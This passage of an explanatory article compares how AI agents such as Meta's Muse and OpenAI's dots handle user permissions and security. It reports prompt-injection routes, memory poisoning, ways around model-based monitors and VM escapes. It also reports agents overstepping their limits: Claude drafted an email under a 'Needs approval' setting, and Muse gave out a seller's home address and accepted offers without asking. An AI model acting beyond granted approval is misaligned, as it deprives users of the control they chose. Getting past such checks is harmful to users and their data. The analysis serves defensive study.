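Users may welcome some unrequested actions, though. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers might appreciate. Without that item, the first group's approval rate falls from 40% to 32%. Participants also had none of their own money or private messages at stake, which may have made them less careful. On the other hand, they saw at most 18 prompts in about 11 minutes, so fatigue had little time to build up.

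### Rules that put off the decision

The third group blocked the fewest unrequested actions even though its members had written their own rules. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which left the decision until later. Every action involving private information was unrequested, so "never" would have blocked them all without interfering with the tasks, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

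Yan concludes that "ask" is not the cautious middle option it appears to be. The study doesn't show why this group approved so readily when prompted. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the group's disadvantage remained statistically reliable against the first group but not the second. Some of the group's members had also joined after random assignment ended.

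A decisive standing approval has the opposite weakness, because it also covers cases the user hasn't thought about. In the screening for a 16-person study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that only three participants read prompts carefully and 13 used "Always allow" just to dismiss them. Someone who chooses "Always allow" when the agent asks to reply to Ana may have authorized it to write to anyone.

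The study's system, Conleash, limits "Always allow" to a stated boundary, such as a particular resource, and asks again when a call falls outside it. Yan similarly suggests that after a user has approved several messages to the same person, the agent could propose a rule for that person alone. For reversible actions, a short countdown could replace the prompt and give the user time to cancel.

Rules about consequences also need a program to identify which tools have those consequences. Yan built one that uses a language model to sort tools by their descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, it missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Yan therefore recommends it as a supplement to fixed enforcement.

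*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compares a wider range of designs. It describes a system for testing "permission assistants", the part of an agent that decides what to ask the user. The team built six assistants and ran each in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. User input could greatly strengthen privacy and security, and help from a model could make deciding less mentally tiring. But no design was best in all cases, and the results depended on whether the simulated users behaved realistically, for example by growing tired of prompts.

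Some decisions need information that only the user has. The Janus paper gives the example of an email asking the agent to forward the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a cousin or a stranger, and the agent may be unable to tell without asking the user. One assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule, but Yan notes that in the tests a rule that suited one case could be wrong for a later one. For example, a user who lets the agent send the reunion details to a cousin hasn't agreed to send them to everyone who claims to be family.

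Because its users are simulated, Janus can compare designs under the same conditions, but it can't establish how attentive real people would be.

### Twenty-one proposals and five products

Michael and Roesner studied how researchers and companies let users set permissions. They collected 30 proposals for agent security between April and early June 2026 and excluded nine, for instance because the same policy applied to every user. That left eight peer-reviewed papers, 12 preprints and one open-source project. They classified each by how users state their wishes, how the system turns those wishes into a policy and how it enforces that policy.

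The 21 systems had three common aims. Twelve tried to keep the user's effort low, often by accepting rules in ordinary language or predicting what the user would want. Eleven gave their policies a formal basis, such as the labels in information-flow control. Twelve enforced policies deterministically, without relying on a model's judgement, so the same action always gets the same answer under the same policy.

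No system fully combined low effort, deterministic enforcement and formal policies. Of the 12 low-effort systems, five also had deterministic enforcement and two had formal policies, but none had both. One reason is that it is hard to translate a user's words into a precise policy.

Michael and Roesner say PRUDENTIA is one of the two systems that came closest, but fault it for the effort it demands of users. That criticism seems a little harsh, given how few approvals the system needed with GPT-5.

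Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. The commercial products generally did better. Michael and Roesner tested five of them in late May and early June 2026, using new accounts and a Gmail account or folder set up for the purpose. They granted a permission, gave the agent a task, repeated the task under each available setting, then withdrew the permission and checked whether the agent could still act.

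| Product | How the user controlled actions | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Needs approval", a model sometimes decided |
| Claude Cowork | Prompts for access to folders and for deletion | An old session kept its permissions if the user reopened it |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | A prompt for every action that a permission covered | No way to approve anything in advance |
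| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permission settings for its remote browser | It took actions that needed approval elsewhere, such as opening Gmail |
| Codex | Prompts, or an optional model reviewer | The reviewer could not be limited to particular tools |

The most troubling result came from Claude, which created an email draft without asking even though "Needs approval" was selected for that action. The browser's log showed that the product had marked the call as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. A user who chose that setting would reasonably expect to be asked, even though the researchers had requested an email and a draft does no harm until someone sends it. The only way to keep the model from deciding whether to ask was to block the tool entirely.

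ChatGPT's agent mode had no approval setting. The agent worked through a browser on a remote computer, where the user could neither approve nor refuse its individual actions. A person used to confirming each action in chat mode could easily assume that the same protection applied.

These products have probably changed since. Michael and Roesner reproduced the Claude behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. Their paper cites news from as late as September but mentions no fix, so it is unclear how Claude behaves now. Other products had finer controls by August. According to Yan, Claude Code had rules that the application enforced for particular tools, commands, folders and websites, and Codex combined approval settings with fixed policies and a sandbox.

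### The address in the keyboard sale

When Matt Robb was selling a keyboard in late September 2026, Meta's Muse gave a buyer his home address, which shows what a standing approval can cover. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's report, the buyer first wrote on a Saturday and Muse replied at once. The buyer arrived several hours later with his wife and daughter, and left after waiting 20 minutes for Robb. An hour later he received an apology saying that Robb had been "tied up".

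The buyer thought he had been talking to Robb throughout, but Robb himself first messaged him 24 hours later. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the two men made amends.

Robb told the Guardian that he had entered his address as the pickup location but had never allowed Muse to share it with buyers. He also said that Muse accepted low offers without asking him. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), he said that a standing setting for Marketplace messages let Muse arrange the pickup, and that he had expected to be asked for approval again before anyone visited.

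Sood (2026) reports in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that David Singleton of Meta replied publicly to Robb, saying he had contacted Robb privately to investigate. Singleton added that when Meta had looked into similar reports, it had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. His reply didn't explain what had happened in Robb's case, and Sood considered it unclear at the time whether Muse had exceeded its permissions.

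Robb's account and Singleton's general statement could both be true. Muse may have asked for permission to answer buyers, received it, and treated the address and the appointment as part of answering. Muse later wrote "I never asked for consent", but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence. A record of what Robb approved and the wording he saw would be much better evidence.

By Robb's account, Muse crossed the boundary between talking to a buyer and inviting one to his home. A narrower approval could have let Muse confirm that the keyboard was available and bargain within a price range, with a separate prompt before it revealed the address. Robb's remedy was to tell Muse not to agree to any more pickups without checking with him. This works only if Muse follows the instruction. A host could instead hold back any message containing the stored address until Robb approved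 it, though it would also have to recognise directions to his door that didn't use the address.

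## How do Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots draw the boundary?

A host that withheld Matt Robb's address until he approved its release would have to check for his approval somewhere Muse couldn't alter the check. Meta says it has built such a place, and OpenAI says its dots go through a separate check before they act. Both companies expect their models to make mistakes and encounter hostile text, so the user's safety depends on what happens after a model proposes a bad action.

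### Muse: two compartments in one machine

Sheasha writes that Meta designed Muse on the assumption that the agent may be under attack, so each user's VM has two compartments. One, which Meta calls the runtime cell, contains the agent, the user's files and every program the agent runs. The services that protect the user run outside it.

The cell is a Linux container with its own file system and network interface. A program with administrator rights inside the cell has only the rights of an ordinary account outside it. The kernel also refuses some kinds of request from the cell, regardless of what the stranger's email contains.

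Muse has a lot of freedom within these limits. According to Sheasha, it starts subagents, builds its own tools, edits itself and writes connectors for services that Meta hasn't covered. Unlike the coding agent Amp, Muse can rewrite much of itself without changing the checks on it, as long as the cell contains it.

But a container shares its kernel with the system around it. A serious kernel flaw could let the agent out of the container and into the part of the VM that holds the checks and credentials, even if the agent couldn't escape the VM itself. Meta filters the container's requests to the kernel, which leaves fewer flaws for an attacker to exploit.

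Meta keeps the user's credentials outside the cell, so Muse can use a mail account without seeing the password or token. For purchases, a wallet from the payments company Stripe generates a single-use card number. As with any credential broker, these measures protect the secret but don't stop Muse from buying the wrong thing. A group of safety models, also outside the cell, scans the main model's inputs and outputs for prompt injection and other threats.

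Meta says that nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless the Sentinel approves it, and Sheasha adds that the agent can't override the Sentinel. If that is true of every route out of the machine, Muse has complete mediation for outgoing actions.

Meta calls the Sentinel an "agent", which suggests that a model makes at least some of its decisions and could get them wrong. Running the Sentinel outside the cell stops Muse from editing it, but the Sentinel still has to read the text Muse tries to send, which an attacker may have influenced.

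The stranger's message might lead Muse to save a false memory, such as a false email address for Ana, or to alter one of its own tools. Muse could do either without contacting the internet. A week later, it could propose a normal-looking email to the false address, and the Sentinel would have little reason to refuse it.

The user can also set fixed limits, for example by letting Muse read mail but not send it. Within those limits, Meta says the user is asked before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. Meta's announcement attributes these questions to the Sentinel in one place and to Muse in another. This matters because an agent that has been deceived shouldn't write the prompt that asks the user to approve its actions.

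Finally, Muse keeps an audit trail of everything it has done and plans to do. A user who reads it in time can cancel a planned action, but the trail itself doesn't block anything.

### Dots: a browser that stays signed in

OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026. They run on its GPT-6 Astra model, according to TechSpot, and each has its own cloud computer. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a protected workspace, secure sign-ins, Custom Rules for users' preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts.

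A dot's browser runs on OpenAI's computers. Since 2 December, a dot can use it to sign in to supported websites with the user's saved logins. These can come from ChatGPT's own password manager, a connected 1Password account or the password manager on a phone. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) sets out the procedure from OpenAI's help pages. With 1Password, it works like this:

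1. The dot asks to sign in to a website.
2. The user chooses a saved login in 1Password, checks the website's address and approves.
3. The browser signs in without showing the password to the model.
4. The dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the site's cookies.

OpenAI had already kept passwords from the model in ChatGPT Work, another part of ChatGPT that can use websites. The August entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) describes a login screen whose contents the model never sees and ChatGPT doesn't store. OpenAI warns that its protections don't cover passwords that users paste into a chat or document.

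The user approves a sign-in once, not each time the dot returns to the site, so a dot let into a mail site to answer Ana may still have access to the whole mailbox next week. A separate setting controls which sites the browser may open. With "Always ask", the dot asks before opening each new site, and OpenAI advises against "Always allow". But permission to open a mail site doesn't distinguish reading a message from deleting it.

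OpenAI adds limits for some actions. The user has to take over to change a password or transfer money, and OpenAI says a dot is designed to ask before making a payment or booking. The reliability of these limits depends on what recognises the action. For example, the button that completes a purchase may be labelled only "Continue". If the dot's own model has to work out that clicking it will spend money, a deceived model can get this wrong, and the dot will then not ask the user first.

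The same applies to Custom Rules. A user's rule such as "write only to people in my contacts" is only an instruction if the model reads it alongside the mail, but it is a deterministic check if other software compares each recipient with the contact list. The "separate check" could be a second model's judgement, a fixed test or both.

Dots also act without being asked. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that detects a $300 price drop on a TV the user bought a few weeks ago. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. To detect the price drop, the dot needs information about the purchase before the user mentions it. Least privilege normally means limiting access to what a task requires, but here the dot needs access to find the task. Whatever checks the dot's actions also has no user request to compare them with.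 Muse makes unprompted suggestions too, so Meta has the same problem.

The Activity view for dots lists what they are doing and the steps they have taken. OpenAI says users can't currently view, delete or directly change individual dot memories, and that turning off ChatGPT's memory doesn't delete what the dot already has. If a hostile email put a false address into a dot's memory, the user couldn't find and remove it. Muse's users can at least tell it to forget something.

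### Which controls depend on a model?

The table sorts the controls by what enforces them. The last column assumes that the acting model has already accepted the stranger's instructions.

| Control | Kind | What the deceived agent might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Muse: VM and runtime cell | Deterministic check | Damage files inside the cell |
| Muse: credentials outside the cell | Fixed permission | Misuse an account without seeing its password |
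| Muse: choice between reading and sending mail | Fixed permission | Anything the chosen setting allows |
| Muse: safety models | Judgement by other models | Act on an injection that they miss |
| Muse: Sentinel | Probably another model's judgement, perhaps with fixed rules | Send anything that the Sentinel wrongly approves |
| Dots: cloud computer | Deterministic check | Misuse any account that the computer can reach |
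| Dots: website access | Fixed permission | Misuse a site that the user has allowed |
| Dots: saved-password sign-in | Fixed permission, granted by the user | Act in the account until the session ends |
| Dots: Custom Rules | Instruction or deterministic check, depending on what applies them | Break a rule that only the model applies |
| Dots: separate check | Model's judgement, deterministic check or both | Take any action that the check wrongly allows |
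| Both: audit trail or Activity view | Record | Anything, though the user may find out |

The deterministic checks mostly control where the agent can go. Models and the user largely determine what it may say and to whom.

### The request about Ana in both designs

Suppose a user asks Muse to reply to Ana with the times the user is free on Friday. The Muse app connects directly to the user's VM, where the agent prepares the model's input. The safety models inspect the text entering and leaving the main model. The main model proposes a search for recent mail. Software outside the cell supplies the credential, and the Sentinel must approve the request before it leaves the machine.

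The mail service returns Ana's message and the stranger's. The safety models can flag the stranger's text before the main model responds to it. If they miss it and the main model proposes sending the stranger a copy of the calendar, the Sentinel can block the action. If the Sentinel approves it, the user should still be asked to confirm, because Meta counts sending email as a sensitive action.

The stranger therefore has to get past the main model, the safety models, probably the Sentinel's model, and the user, which together offer better protection than any one of them alone. But a message that gets past one model may get past another, and Yan's experiment showed that people readily approve actions they didn't request. A user who had given Muse read-only access to mail would be safe from this email even if every model failed, but would have to write to Ana without Muse's help.

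A dot could answer Ana through a connected mail app or through the mail website. If it uses the website, the user first approves opening the site in the browser and logging in. The dot then reads the inbox page, which may show the stranger's subject line next to Ana's. It types a reply, and the separate check runs before the dot acts. Whether the user sees the reply before it is sent may depend on what they have allowed the dot to do on its own.

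If the stranger's message deceives the dot, the saved password stays safe, but the dot can still send the calendar because the browser is already signed in. OpenAI says its defences reduce the risk from malicious instructions but "do not eliminate it".

| | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent runs | A VM in Meta's cloud | A computer and browser in OpenAI's cloud |
| Who holds the credentials | Secure storage in the user's VM, outside the runtime cell | A password manager, which may be OpenAI's own, holds saved logins; the cloud browser holds signed-in sessions |
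| What checks an action | The Sentinel, plus safety models that inspect the main model's input and output | A separate check, together with Custom Rules and the website setting |
| When the user is asked | Before sensitive actions, such as sending mail or buying something | Before using a saved login, paying or booking, and before opening a new site under "Always ask" |
| What the company can technically access | The user's VM and the text that the model reads | Probably the browser's sessions and the text that the model reads |

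The entry for OpenAI's access is an inference. OpenAI runs the computer, the browser and the model, so it can probably read the data that passes through them unless it has encrypted that data in a way that prevents OpenAI itself from reading it. Meta has promised that kind of encryption in Muse Confidential VM.

Both products also have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders, a combination known as the "lethal trifecta". The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) mentions a proposal that agents in higher-risk uses should not have all three at once. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Meta and OpenAI.

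An agent that answers mail needs all three, but each can be limited. The Forum suggests that an email agent could read only messages from trusted senders, see only part of the inbox or write only to approved recipients. Any of these limits could stop the theft of Friday's calendar. Limiting the agent to approved recipients would probably inconvenience this user least, because Ana is already in the contacts, but it would also stop the agent from answering a new client or a landlord.

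### What outsiders have found

Most of what is known about these controls comes from the companies that sell the products, whose documents describe what each control is for. Learning how often the controls work requires attacking them or watching them in use.

*Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Meta's engineers found several flaws in the weeks before Muse's release, some of them in the Linux software that runs Muse's VMs. According to a source at Meta and internal documents, at least one flaw could have let an ordinary Muse customer break out of a VM and read sensitive internal Meta databases.

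The Sentinel is of little use against this kind of attack because it is meant to stop an agent from harming its own user, and here the user is attacking everyone else. Instead, the isolation between VMs protects each customer's mail from other customers.

Meta's infrastructure executives later told their staff that "a sudden spike in reported KVM escapes" had contributed to an urgent effort to harden the service. (KVM is the part of Linux that runs VMs.) Engineers reduced what the agents could reach and limited the network addresses open to the machines that run them. The effort began on 27 August, 12 days before the launch, and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of it probably continued after the launch.

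Koebler's source said that Meta had rushed out "half-baked protections" and that many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. This anonymous account of colleagues' opinions is weaker evidence than the post in which executives confirmed the flaws and the hurry. Koebler notes that a security push before a major launch isn't necessarily unusual. Meta told him it was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private.

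Another flaw, which came to light after the launch, could have let an attacker into a user's VM, according to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026). An outside researcher reported it through Meta's bug bounty, which pays people who find security flaws. Meta at first gave it the company's third-highest severity rating, Reuters adds. For the user, such a break-in could be as bad as an escape, since the VM holds the data and credentials for every service they have connected.

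In November, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described internal posts by Meta employees who used Muse. Some had received messages about childcare, career advice and product orders that seemed meant for other people. One got two bank balances, although he said he had never told Muse about a bank account. He feared the balances were someone else's.

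There are at least two possible explanations. Muse may have mixed up data from different accounts, which would mean isolation failed somewhere between the VMs and the shared services they use. Or the model may have invented the balances. Reuters reports that Muse had also made up information about purchases. An invented balance would be a nuisance but wouldn't expose anyone's finances. Meta could tell which happened by checking whether any customer's accounts held those amounts at the time.

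The cause of another incident is clearer. Muse reminded an employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she hadn't knowingly given it access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Signal's encryption ends at the phone, where notifications show readable text. Meta says that people choose which apps Muse connects to, but Muse got this message through notifications, without the employee choosing to connect Signal.

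Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which draws on the company's own testing, describes the model as susceptible, like many of its peers, to prompt injection when it works as an agent. This is why so much of Muse's security depends on the parts around the model. The report covers an earlier version than the one in Muse at launch, so the newer model may resist prompt injection better.

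Meta invites outsiders to test the whole system through a bug bounty. It pays up to $300,000 for an escape from the VM and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user. OpenClaw, by contrast, closes reports that show only an injection. The payouts show which failures Meta takes seriously, but not what fraction of attacks succeed.

Michael and Roesner finished testing approval settings before either product launched, so their results don't cover Muse or dots. To measure the Sentinel independently of the model's own resistance to attack, a tester could take full control of an agent inside the runtime cell, propose forbidden messages, and count how many reached the internet. A similar test could measure the separate check in dots.

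Xcelcor read OpenAI's help pages but didn't test the settings on an account. It recommends starting with a site where a mistake would do little harm and leaving the bank for later. It found no public list of supported websites and no help page explaining how to remove a login from ChatGPT's password manager.

### Who answers for a failure?

Meta made Muse's model, host agent and checks, and OpenAI is in much the same position with dots. If either agent sends Friday's calendar to a stranger, the user knows which company to complain to, but that company also holds most of the records.

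Responsibility is harder to place when different companies are involved. An OpenClaw user might run the host agent at home, use a model from Anthropic and connect a mailbox at Google. The Frontier Model Forum divides the work of securing such a system by role:

| Party | What the Forum expects | In the request about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Defend against prompt injection and help others build safeguards | Train the model to resist the stranger's message |
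| Deployer, which offers the agent to users | Isolate the agent, limit its access, watch for unusual behaviour and, where appropriate, keep logs | Restrict who can receive the calendar |
| Provider of tools or of the host software | Supply parts that others build into their agents | Make a mail connector that does only what its description says |
| Outside service | Detect the agent's scope of authority, where it can | Refuse to send if the agent may only read |
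| User | Choose what to use the agent for and what to let it do | Connect the mailbox and set its permissions |

The third row has little in it because the Forum's list defines these providers but includes no security tasks for them, even though a tool provider can change a connector after the user has approved it. The list also doesn't fit agents run at home very well, because someone who installs OpenClaw is both user and deployer, and so takes on the isolation, monitoring and logging that Meta's engineers handle for Muse.

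After the calendar leaks, the model's developer could say that no model resists every injection, the host's developer could say that the user had allowed the agent to send mail, and the mail provider could say that the token was valid. All three could be right, so it helps to apply the Forum's principle that guidance should follow the layers each party controls, and ask who could have stopped the message.

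Whoever ran the host agent is mainly responsible for this leak. The host had the user's request, the recipient and the text, and it could have refused the call. The mail service received the recipient and the text but not the request. The model's developer could have made the bad proposal less likely but could not control whether the host carried it out. If the connector had secretly copied the message elsewhere, its operator would be mainly responsible. Who pays compensation is a separate question that depends on contracts and law.

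The Forum correctly observes that the potential damage grows with the permissions the user grants, but this framing can put too much of the burden on the user. The employee whose Muse read a Signal notification hadn't knowingly granted that access. The Forum also warns that approval prompts may create an illusion of oversight when people click through them, so a record that someone clicked "Allow" is weak evidence that they accepted the risk.

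To assign responsibility, investigators also need to know who acted. With OAuth, the service can record which software received the token. When a dot signs in with a saved password, it uses the same login as its owner, so the website may be unable to tell from the login which of them sent a message and may have no way to block one without the other. Saved passwords let an agent use sites that have no connector, but they leave a less informative record.

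Existing standards cover part of this. The Forum says that several frameworks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) remain relevant to the infrastructure under an agent. One of them, SP 800-63, covers how organizations establish a person's identity and how that person signs in. With an agent, a service also has to verify that the software is acting for that person at that moment and within specific limits. The Forum lists identity management as an open research question.

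MCP can carry some of that information, since its tokens are tied to a service and a set of scopes. But the Forum cautions that the security of these controls depends on "implementation discipline" as well as the protocol. The many open servers that Zhou and colleagues found support this point, since a server that doesn't identify its callers can't help establish afterwards whose agent made a request.
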